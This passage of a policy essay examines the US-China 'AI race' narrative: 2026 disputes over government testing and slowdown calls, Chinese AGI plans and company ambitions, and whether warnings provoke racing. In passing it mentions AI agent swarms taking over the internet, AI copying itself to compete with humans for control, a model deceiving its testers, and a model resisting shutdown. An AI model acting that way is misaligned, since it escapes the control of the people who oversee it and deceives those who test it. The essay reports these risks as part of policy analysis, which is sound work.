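The lobbying therefore seems to have delayed and weakened the measure without stopping it. Even the final version was a move towards oversight compared with what the administration had done before.

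Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft but conceded that it had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, and government testers might struggle to keep up, since companies had recently released six models in three months. However, a testing period delays a model's release more than it delays research. The company can work on its next model during testing, and foreign competitors have to wait longer to study the current one. Testing would therefore probably have shortened America's lead over China by less than 90 days.

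Trump doesn't seem to have acted under pressure from voters. His former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had just asked him to make testing mandatory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, 79% of Republican voters favoured government testing before release. The institute campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so its poll deserves some caution, but Kahn reports that other polls also found most Republicans worried about AI.

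### Officials answer the calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI companies must slow the improvement of their models. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Several of their companies had previously cited China when asking for lighter rules.

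Trump rejected calls for an AI slowdown. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said during a visit to Ireland, adding that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that he called warnings about AI's dangers exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them. In a phone call with Nvidia head Jensen Huang during a conference on 14 September, he called them a hoax. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* also quotes his claim that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

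Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the risk more seriously but came to a similar conclusion. He told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He was content for companies to slow down voluntarily and offered to meet their leaders to discuss the right balance. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that he wanted Congress to resist any "emergency moratorium". Johnson's position is hard to defend on the basis of China alone, because China would gain as much ground if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily as it would under a law that slowed them by the same amount.

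Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken a more mixed position in the months before. That spring, after Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI, Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. But he reportedly also wanted Trump to sign the testing order, and the Wall Street Journal reported that he might lead official talks with China about AI. He evidently didn't think competing with China ruled out testing models or talking to Beijing.

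In September, Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, acknowledged the risk of rogue AI but said "the far bigger risk" is a hostile power with better AI than America's, according to Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need*. Unlike Trump, Hassett might in principle change his mind if he came to think that losing control of AI was more likely. In May he had suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the White House chief of staff publicly rebuked him for it.

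Sacks objected on different grounds, saying that Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", in which established companies use rules to hold back newer competitors. That worry is reasonable, since leading companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission to slow down. That argument leaves out what a company risks by slowing down alone.

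Several Democrats wanted Congress to act. Representative Ro Khanna called for a full pause on AI that improves itself, and some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

### Would the rules have failed anyway?

Many of these decisions might have been made without a race with China. An unnamed source told reporters that Trump postponed the May order because he "just hates regulation". His comments in September suggest that he considers the danger a hoax, which would give him little reason to slow AI down even without a foreign rival. Vice President Vance has warned that heavy regulation could kill the AI industry just as it takes off, an argument that doesn't depend on competition with China. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, a speaker named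 Edelman doubts that the race drives most American policy. He thinks people overuse it as an explanation because it is simple.

Comparing the last two administrations supports this view. Biden's officials believed in the race at least as strongly as Trump's, and more of them thought it was a race to AGI. Yet they required companies to report safety tests, and Trump revoked that requirement. Biden said in his farewell address that America must lead China in AI and that AI needed safeguards. Belief in a race with China is compatible with some regulation, and the two presidents' general attitudes to regulation probably explain more of the difference between them than their beliefs about the race do.

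Washington also did not always act as if every month mattered. In spring 2025 the Trump administration tightened its limits on chip exports, which cost Nvidia about $8 billion in sales in a single quarter. It later let Nvidia ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the government has not consistently raced. Sacks would reply that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which fits his idea of the race but fits poorly with Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins. A government that believed Trump's claim would be unlikely to sell its rival chips for training better models while treating a voluntary testing period as too great a risk to its lead.

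The narrative made the most difference to policies that would have had no purpose without China. The export controls of 2022 are the best example, and some of the Pentagon's spending may be another. The strongest evidence that it affected safety rules is the postponed order. The text was ready and the guests were on their way when Trump postponed it, giving the lead over China as his reason. That may not have been his real reason, but Sacks evidently expected it to persuade him. This suggests that the China argument can change the outcome of a close decision, particularly when the person deciding already dislikes the rule. The ban on state laws failed despite the China argument, and the argument's effect on SB 1047 is uncertain.

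Abiri also blames the race for weak international agreements. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments agreed to work together on the risks of frontier AI, but their only firm commitment was to meet again. The G7, a group of rich democracies, made its reporting scheme for advanced AI voluntary. Rivalry probably contributed, but governments often begin with vague declarations when a problem is new, and the G7 scheme was weak even though China isn't a member.

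Many of the people who warned about China were sincere. Matheny had studied catastrophic risks before he worked on AI policy, and Amodei has argued for export controls that Nvidia, a much larger company than his own, opposes. But they couldn't control how others used their arguments. In July 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". When he called for a slower pace three years later, Johnson answered with much the same argument.

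## Is China racing to build AGI, and do American warnings push it to?

Johnson's case against a moratorium depends on what China would do during one. People who say China is racing to AGI may mean that its government has made AGI a national goal, that Chinese companies are trying to build it, or that the state is working on it in secret. Official plans and budgets are the best evidence about the government, though officials write plans partly to impress. For companies, hiring and research are better evidence than speeches, because a founder who needs investors has a reason to sound ambitious. A secret programme would show only in indirect signs, such as large computing centres with no obvious customers.

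### What does the government plan?

China's published policy is mostly about putting AI to use. The State Council's "AI+" plan, issued in August 2025, aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to *Коммунисты и ИИ* (2026), a column in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, counts 52 mentions of AI in the March 2026 five-year plan, about five times as many as in the previous one. He connects this interest to problems at home. China's population is shrinking and ageing, and robots could do some of the work, but youth unemployment is 19%, and AI might make that worse.

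Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to AGI. They wrote that most of the government's influential advisers doubted AGI was imminent and thought today's methods, though promising, would probably not be enough to reach it. China's leaders had not made AGI a national target, and there was no sign of a project like the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues, who cite a 2025 debate in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *Is China racing to AGI?*, add that AI development is not yet as secret as the nuclear arms race was.

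China's public spending is consistent with this. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes an $8.2 billion Chinese state fund for AI start-ups, when planned investment in OpenAI's Stargate project alone was $100 billion to $500 billion. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance were investing tens of billions more, but less than their American competitors. The Chinese government's stated goals for 2030 were a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries.

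Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, told officials to take *tongyong rengong zhineng* seriously, a phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. More recently, a senior official called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), a republished Wall Street Journal report.

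It is also unclear how much the focus on applications reflects what Beijing wants and how much it reflects the limits on what China can build. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the different direction of Chinese AI to both industry constraints and government policy. While China is short of advanced chips, it has good reason to prefer cheap AI that many people can use. If chips became plentiful, Beijing might become more interested in AGI, and it would already have the power plants, computing network and trained workers needed to build it.

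### What do the companies want?

Several leading Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reports that DeepSeek hopes to at least double the size of every department to become a "driving force" in developing AGI. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, plans to spend the proceeds of a stock-market listing on building AGI.

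Some of these companies also want AI that improves itself, the step many Americans fear most. Zhipu's co-founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would focus on this for two years, in what he called the "Touch High Project". He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research on how AI systems make decisions. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

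These statements could be partly for show, since a company about to sell shares benefits from announcing a grand ambition. Hiring is more convincing evidence that Chinese companies are pursuing AGI. Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, and he wants to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, according to NDTV's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Yao Shunyu Joins Tencent to Lead China’s AGI Push*. ByteDance hired a research vice-president from Google DeepMind. NDTV also reports that uncertainty about American immigration policy has encouraged some Chinese researchers to return home. If so, American policy has helped China compete, separately from any effect of warnings about AGI.

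Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote in 2025 that the race to AGI was between American companies. That claim was probably too strong even then, and the statements and hiring of 2026 make it hard to defend. Their claim about the government has held up better.

Chinese developers may nevertheless have something less dramatic in mind than their American competitors. The LessWrong writer jacquesthibs has the impression that they have started to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Yao, for instance, thinks China's advantage may lie in smaller, efficient models that do everyday tasks reliably. Some engineers at Chinese companies told the Wall Street Journal that an existential threat seemed distant because their companies were still months or more behind. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggests that people at American companies may see more dangerous behaviour because their models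 are more advanced. If she is right, Chinese developers might become more worried as they catch up.

### Could there be a secret programme?

In 2017, Altman reportedly described an "AGI Manhattan Project" to American officials. They found no evidence of it, and neither did Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke eight years later. This makes it less likely that such a programme exists, but how much less depends on how likely outsiders would be to notice it.

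Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance of a secret programme, and a 70% chance that signs of it would have been seen by now if it existed. If none have been seen, the analyst should lower the estimate to about 3%. If the chance of seeing signs was only 20%, the estimate should drop only to about 8%. This example uses invented numbers and leaves out false alarms, but it shows why it would be a mistake either to treat a lack of signs as proof that there is no programme, as happened with Soviet biological weapons, or to ignore it, as General Groves did with the German bomb.

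A Chinese project as large as those of the leading American companies would be hard to hide, because it would need many of China's scarce advanced chips and probably some of its best-known researchers. The government could take chips from private companies, but that would slow those companies down, and outsiders might wrongly blame American export controls. A smaller project, perhaps one that adapted published Chinese models for military use, would be much easier to hide, but it would not be a race to AGI.

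### What prompted the 2017 plan?

Rendall and colleagues warn that the race narrative could push China into a race, but they don't test this. One could test it by looking at what China did after particular American moves and asking whether it would have done the same anyway. A policy that was already under way before the American move is poor evidence of a reaction.

The first case is the State Council's AI plan of July 2017. Many people trace it to AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind that beat the best human players of the board game Go.

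| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| July 2015 | The State Council includes AI in its "Internet Plus" programme |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion |
| May 2016 | Chinese ministries issue a three-year plan for AI |
| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI policy and research |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, China's best player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen |
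| July 2017 | The State Council publishes its plan to lead the world by 2030 |

Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The 2017 plan also describes AI as a new focus of international competition and notes that developed countries had made it a national strategy, so its drafters were evidently watching other governments.

But China had begun to support AI before AlphaGo's matches, and it would very likely have published some national plan without them, as many other countries soon did. AlphaGo and the White House reports probably made the plan come earlier or made it more ambitious, though nobody can say by how much.

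AlphaGo was a technical achievement, and the White House reports were mainly about research, jobs and public benefits, although one showed that China had overtaken the United States in papers on deep learning. Neither was a warning about China, so the episode supports the claim that a country reacts to a rival's progress and plans. It provides little evidence about the effect of frightening speeches, which mostly came later, when the Chinese plan alarmed Washington.

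### Did the chip controls speed China up?

The October 2022 export controls are a better test of how hostile American policy affects China. China has since worked hard to produce its own chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. That July, a Communist Party resolution on reform included plans to overcome the country's technological "chokepoints".

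But China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It started its chip fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic chips in "Made in China 2025" the following year. American restrictions on the Chinese companies ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 gave it another reason to hurry. So China would have pursued self-reliance without the 2022 controls, but probably with less money and less cooperation from its own companies. Chinese AI developers that could buy all the Nvidia chips they wanted would have had little reason to use worse ones from Huawei.

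The controls also made it harder for Chinese companies to train AI models. RAND explains that companies short of computing power have to choose between improving their models now and making themselves less vulnerable to sanctions later. Engineers who are adapting software to domestic chips, for example, aren't improving models. Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's in September 2026, according to VandeHei. So the controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far, although they sped up Chinese chipmaking. In the long run, they could speed up Chinese AI too if they leave China with a chip industry that Washington can no longer restrict.

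Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls make China look for leverage over the United States, perhaps even over Taiwan. The Taiwan part is speculation, but China has found leverage in minerals. VandeHei reports that it dominates the refining of 19 of 20 minerals important to AI and related technologies, and has restricted exports of half of the 20. The resulting spiral of hostility may slow both countries down, since each is withholding something the other needs.

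The controls have done clearer damage to trust. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that American experts blame the controls for making it harder to work with China on AI governance. The United States also put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on a trade blacklist, and the international network of government AI safety institutes left out Chinese institutions. These measures may have been justified for other reasons, but they are stronger evidence that rivalry hinders cooperation than that it speeds up AGI.

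### What did the American alarm over DeepSeek change?

DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in the United States. On 27 January 2025, a week after its release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. Three weeks later, Xi Jinping met the heads of China's leading private technology companies, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In April, China passed a law to protect private businesses, and in August it published the AI+ plan.

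Most of these steps started before the American alarm, so they did not begin as a reaction to it. Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ initiative in March 2024. The business law came out of the Party's July 2024 resolution. The $8.2 billion fund dates from mid-January 2025, a few days before R1. Liang met Li on the day R1 came out, before most Americans had heard of his company.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the government put more effort into AI+ because Chinese models had become so good. Foreign alarm may have helped convince the government that they were good, but DeepSeek's results would have been impressive without it. The additional effort went into getting businesses to use AI, which would be an odd response if the government had just concluded it was in a race to AGI.

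The alarm may have had more effect on secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. One would expect this sort of change at the start of a more serious race, though it is still far from a secret weapons programme.

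### The reaction to Mythos

The clearest example of a Chinese reaction came in 2026, after Anthropic released Mythos. The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing "responded with alarm and pushed domestic companies to match the technology". In August, Zhipu said it had matched it.

Chinese companies would probably have built something similar eventually, because AI that gets better at writing software also tends to get better at finding flaws in it. But Beijing seems to have pushed them to match a particular American model soon after it appeared, and that push is hard to explain without the model. The newspaper doesn't say whether the government offered money, set deadlines or merely encouraged the companies, so it's hard to tell how much time the pressure saved.

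Beijing was worried about what Mythos could do, and would have been even if no American politician had ever mentioned a race. A model that can break into a rival's computer systems creates a security dilemma, because the same model can also be used for defence. Anthropic's reluctance to release Mythos widely may have added to the problem, since a company that calls its own model too dangerous for general use also tells foreign governments that it is worth having. That doesn't mean Anthropic should have released it.

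### How Beijing heard the calls for a slowdown

Two days before Amodei published his September 2026 essay, Chinese readers could already read about the dangers that worried him in the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party. Its report, translated by Cowhig (2026), relayed three Anthropic researchers' warnings that AI could destroy humanity within the decade, and did not treat the warnings as an American trick.

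Amodei's essay got a very different reception. Besides a slower pace, Amodei called for tighter export controls on chips and action against Chinese companies that allegedly "distil" American models by training their own on the output, and wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world. On 13 September the Global Times replied that the essay seemed reasonable but had a "hidden agenda" against Chinese AI, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). The next day Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI.

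On 16 September the Global Times quoted experts who thought that Amodei's call to slow down and Johnson's refusal to impose a moratorium were both meant to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said that American companies wanted to keep running while everyone else slowed down. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute for international trade, said Americans assume that other countries would treat them the way Americans would treat others.

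The charge is partly true. Amodei openly proposed to hold China back while American companies slowed down, and a Chinese official could reasonably notice that this would preserve the American lead. But the newspaper's experts attributed two opposite policies, slowing down and refusing to slow down, to the same hostile motive. If they see both as containment, nothing the United States does about its own pace could reassure them. Jervis warned about this habit of reading threats into partly cooperative gestures.

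American officials made the interpretation easier to believe. Johnson and Bessent had both said that the United States must stay ahead of China, and the Global Times quoted them as evidence within days. This is a rare case in which we can trace how American statements about the race reached a Chinese audience and added to suspicion there. The statements affected a newspaper's coverage, but there is no sign that they changed Chinese spending.

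The Global Times isn't the Chinese government, and other responses were less dismissive of the danger. Gao Wen, who advises the government on AI strategy, told a conference in Hong Kong that development came first and that fears alone should not restrict it. But he also supported limits on systems that might go beyond their design or change their own goals, according to sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. Many alignment researchers worry about such systems.

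Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long warning about AI the day after Amodei's essay. NDTV Profit's *China Spy Chief Warns Of AI Risks As Anthropic CEO Urges Brakes* points out that he did not mention the American proposals and that nothing suggests he timed his article as a reply. He warned mainly that foreign enemies might use AI to spread rumours, steal data or attack infrastructure, but also that countries ahead in AI could use national security as an excuse for technology controls. Like Hassett in Washington, he worries largely about who controls AI.

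Chinese authorities have also warned about losing control of AI. In 2025 the country's internet regulator warned that AI might suddenly become more intelligent, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a China analyst cited by jacquesthibs, considers this the strongest such language in a Chinese publication of that authority. The journal did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

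So Beijing had at least two reasons to reject the September proposals even if it thought AI was dangerous. A pause that freezes everyone's position hurts a country that is behind more, and this one came with demands for more sanctions. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that in August a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster set a condition for serious talks with the United States: proof that American AI companies faced the same safety, disclosure and audit rules as Chinese ones. The demand may have been a bargaining tactic, but it suggests that Beijing might have responded better to an American slowdown without new sanctions and with rules that outsiders could check.

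### How strong is the evidence for a self-fulfilling race?

The evidence that American warnings have pushed China to race to AGI is weak. The best-documented Chinese reactions were to American actions, such as the chip restrictions and the release of Mythos. American officials may have restricted chips partly because they believed in a race to AGI, so the race narrative could have influenced China indirectly. But the main results of the restrictions so far have been more Chinese chipmaking and less trust.

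One piece of evidence also suggests that American rhetoric alone doesn't quickly set off a race. The congressional commission's call for an American Manhattan Project in November 2024 was the kind of rhetoric most likely to provoke one, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no Chinese equivalent in 2025, and Beijing's next big AI policy was about adoption. Perhaps Chinese officials noticed that Washington hadn't funded the project. A well-funded American programme might get a different response.

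Chinese companies talked more about superintelligence from late 2025, after several years of American talk about a race. This timing is consistent with a self-fulfilling race, but also with Chinese developers following the technology or copying the language that had helped American companies raise money.

The best evidence that American warnings push China to race would be internal Chinese documents that give American plans as the reason for starting an AGI programme. Without such documents, analysts could watch for a sudden transfer of chips and money from many companies to a single state project. The transfer would be especially strong evidence if it followed an American announcement that contained no new technology, because Beijing would then be reacting to the announcement itself. Another sign would be Chinese companies no longer publishing their best models.

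The claim would look much weaker if the United States started a well-funded AGI project and China kept spending mainly on adopting AI for the next few years. It would also look weaker if documents showed that China had begun its own AGI programme before American officials started talking about a race. Neither finding would rule out the possibility that China was reacting in secret.

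## How can one warn about a rival without feeding a race?

Several Chinese companies say they are trying to build AGI, so somebody may one day have good reason to warn that one of them is close. Without a warning, other countries may have no defences ready, much as Western governments were unprepared for the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. But an exaggerated warning can give the rival a reason to hurry, and it can lead a country to build something dangerous in response to a threat that doesn't exist, as happened with the missile gap.

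How someone words a warning can decide whether it is worth giving at all. Suppose a warning prevents harm worth *b* if the threat is real and causes harm worth *c* if it isn't. If *q* is the chance that the threat is real, the warning does more good than harm when *qb* > (1 − *q*)*c*, which simplifies to

*q* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If *b* is 10 and *c* is 4, the threat has to be at least 29% likely to justify a warning. If more careful wording cuts *c* to 1, a 9% chance is enough. These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out the harm that a true warning can do, for instance by making a close rival go faster.

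### What talk of a race can do

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, treat talk of an AI race as a danger in its own right. They distinguish three kinds of risk:

- Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. It presents AI as a contest with one winner, so countries become more suspicious of each other and think less about what they want AI for.
- A real race can lead developers to neglect safety and governance, and it makes conflict more likely, whoever wins.
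- A victory could give one company or country far too much power over everyone else.

Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019, *AGI*) adds in slides for a later talk that "beliefs matter". A race to AGI could start once people think that AGI is imminent and that the winner's lead would be unassailable, whether or not they are right.

The fear about governance has most clearly come true, at least in the United States. Abiri quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". Transformer quotes an essay against AI safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". In 2026, Trump postponed the testing order, citing America's lead over China. All three might have opposed the rules anyway, but competition with China gave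 them a respectable argument for doing so.

There is less evidence that companies have neglected safety because of a foreign rival. Google hurried out a chatbot after ChatGPT, but it was competing with another American company for customers. The United States and China have restricted each other's access to chips and minerals without fighting over AI, and nobody has won the race. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were nearing AGI, but this remains speculation.

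Later critics worry most that talk of a race will cause one. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) argues that AI companies' us-versus-them language wins government support but gives China an incentive to race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* describes a collection of Cambridge essays that make a similar argument. China's record so far only weakly supports this argument, since Beijing has reacted more to chip controls and new models than to speeches.

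Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh want AI researchers to use their influence to describe AI as something countries could develop together and share. This might raise questions that people overlook when they treat AI as a race. For example, Chatham House (2023), a British think tank, argues that a country's ability to use AI well also depends on the rule of law, a free press and education outside science and technology. But talk of cooperation doesn't eliminate hostile rivals, so a government would still need a way to hear about real threats.

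The effect of this language on policy is hard to measure. In *Mainframes*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than 4,000 articles on AI from Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, dating from 2012 to 2019, for descriptions of AI as a competition, such as an "arms race" or a "battle for talent". It recorded whether each description was used to explain events, to push for change or to criticise the comparison. Most were used to explain events, but the share used to push for change or criticise the comparison grew.

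The Americans who most often used the idea of competition to push for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, groups that would receive public money for AI, vote on it or spend it. The share of AI articles that described a competition peaked in 2015, two years before China published its national plan, so the plan can't have started this way of talking. However, CSET's count includes competition between companies, and it shows who used the language, not whether it changed any budgets.

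CSET also points out that the phrase "arms race" gives a government very little guidance. AI has many uses, and a country that wants to "win" still has to decide which of them matter.

### Do people want more speed when they hear about a rival?

Survey experiments on this question seem rare. The closest is in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then based at Oxford. The researchers randomly assigned Americans to read one of three short news articles or none. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this worsened an arms race, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

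| Article | Person quoted | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A senior National Security Council official | Little change |
| An arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war | Elon Musk | Agreement with military investment fell by 27% |
| An arms race could increase the risk of catastrophic war, and AI should serve all people | Stephen Hawking | Little change |

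This is mildly encouraging, because the nationalist article did not make people noticeably keener on military AI. But everyone in the experiment, including those who read no article, had first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how talk of a race affects people who haven't heard it. It also can't show whether Musk's article worked because of its message or because Musk wrote it, since Hawking's article warned of the same war and changed little. The questions were also about military spending, not about building AGI faster.

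Many respondents saw no conflict between arming and cooperating. Support for one was almost unrelated to support for the other (a correlation of −0.05), and 29% of those who wanted cooperation also wanted more military investment. GovAI concludes that people who warn about an arms race need to explain the trade-off.

Opinion polls also give different impressions depending on whether they mention a trade-off. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 Americans rated US leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10 for importance. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that when the polling firm Change Research made 2,702 voters choose in April 2026, most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Similarly, pollsters at the AI Policy Institute told TIME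 that most people choose a "third path" of development with guardrails when it is offered. These polls show that many voters want both safety and leadership, but they don't show how a speech about China would change voters' minds.

Exaggerated claims about China would find a receptive audience. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 and found that 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, while 12% thought the United States was. RAND found that people who knew more about AI were neither more nor less worried about Chinese leadership in it, and infers that the worry comes mainly from people's views of China rather than of AI. If so, a warning about a Chinese model may persuade people who don't know what the model can do.

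Developers' decisions matter more than voters' opinions, and an experiment with a simple game gives some idea of how competitors behave. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 people. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more money. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

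Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted that more danger would make them more careful. Players responded more to their opponents. If an opponent had just made an unsafe choice, the odds that a player would make one next nearly doubled. Players who were behind also took more risks, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data.

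If developers behave the same way, news that a rival is cutting corners might increase their recklessness more than news about the danger reduces it. But the players responded to real moves rather than rumours, and each risked only their own winnings. The researchers also looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment.

### Warnings about AI can attract racers too

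A warning can start a race even if it doesn't mention a rival. If a researcher says a technology could give its owner control of the world, some listeners will want to stop it and others will want to own it. Fear of what Google might do with AGI, for example, helped persuade OpenAI's founders to start another company to build it. The forum entry *AI race* calls such races an "information hazard", a risk that comes from spreading true information.

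A Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), argues that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it and helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. Its proposal to discuss present harms instead would be a mistake if the future danger is real. But the editorial is right that it is hard to say AI could destroy us without also suggesting that it is immensely powerful.

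The RAND payoffs from earlier show how the two messages can cancel out. With a prize of 10 for the winner and a shared danger of 4, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to do the same. Suppose a warning changes what both governments believe:

| What the warning makes them believe | Trust needed to hold back |
| --- | --- |
| The danger is twice as great | 25% |
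| The prize is twice as great | No amount is enough |
| Both are twice as great | 56% |

If a researcher persuades officials that AI is both more dangerous and more valuable to the winner than they had thought, the officials may become slightly less willing to wait.

Warning people about the dangers of AI might increase their support for military uses of it. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous also think it is powerful and want their own army to have it. The survey can't confirm this, because it found an association and did not test any warnings.

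Warnings also tend to lose their conditions as people pass them on. "The first country to build a self-improving AI might gain a lasting lead, if small leads compound" can turn into "we have to beat China". Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* points out that no part of American car policy is about winning a "car race" with China, and suggests that some people heard futurists talk about an AI race and repeated the phrase without examining the assumptions behind it.

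EFF, an American digital rights group, wrote *The Cautious Path to Strategic Advantage* (2018) mainly for the armed forces. The paper warned that AI systems were easy to fool, failed in unexpected ways and lacked common sense, and it advised keeping them out of target selection and most command systems. An officer who believes this has a reason to wait even if a rival goes ahead.

This only works while it is true, and AI has become much more capable since 2018. The version that remains most accurate is about control. "Nobody could control this, including whoever builds it" makes the technology much less attractive than "whoever controls this will rule the world". If researchers think both are possible, they should say so, but explain that the second depends on learning how to control the technology, which nobody has done.

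### What should alignment researchers publish and say?

Alignment researchers have to describe what AI can do to show why it is dangerous, but they can usually do this without explaining how to build it. For example, they could publish a finding that a model deceived its testers, with enough detail for others to check it, but leave out a training method that would mainly make models more capable. If they find that a model can break into a certain kind of software, they should tell the people who can repair it before telling everyone else. When readers would need dangerous details to check a claim, the researchers could show those details to a few independent experts instead.

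Researchers could also avoid turning safety results into contests between countries. A report that a Chinese model resists shutdown is useful to everyone, including the model's developer. A headline about China overtaking America adds little useful information and could encourage racing. If the size of a lead matters, researchers should say which ability they measured and how uncertain the result is.

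If alignment researchers stay silent, officials will still hear about China, but mostly from people who are selling something. Some people may still conclude that it is safer to say nothing. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership of the Czech company GoodAI, who helped to organise a 2017 workshop in Tokyo on avoiding an AI race, wrote that fearmongering about AI in the media could only damage constructive dialogue. That claim was probably too sweeping, since frightening warnings have also started serious discussions.

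Researchers who mention a rival to get attention should consider how others will use the argument later. When Amodei asked for a slower pace, Johnson gave him much the same answer that Amodei had once given to calls for a pause.

### Five tests for a warning

A responsible warning about a rival should pass these tests:

1. **Can others check the evidence?** If it is secret, someone independent should be able to see it. Altman's reported "I've heard things" about a Chinese AGI project fails this test.
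2. **Does it keep what the rival can do apart from what the rival wants?** It should also say which ability is involved. Bauschard suggests asking whether a lead exists outside a benchmark, whether the rival could use it on a large scale, whether countermeasures would defeat it and whether it would survive the next model release.
3. **Does it say how uncertain the speaker is?** Ideally, it gives a probability and a date, and says what evidence would change the speaker's mind.
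4. **Does the speaker declare an interest?** Listeners need to know which claims to check most carefully.
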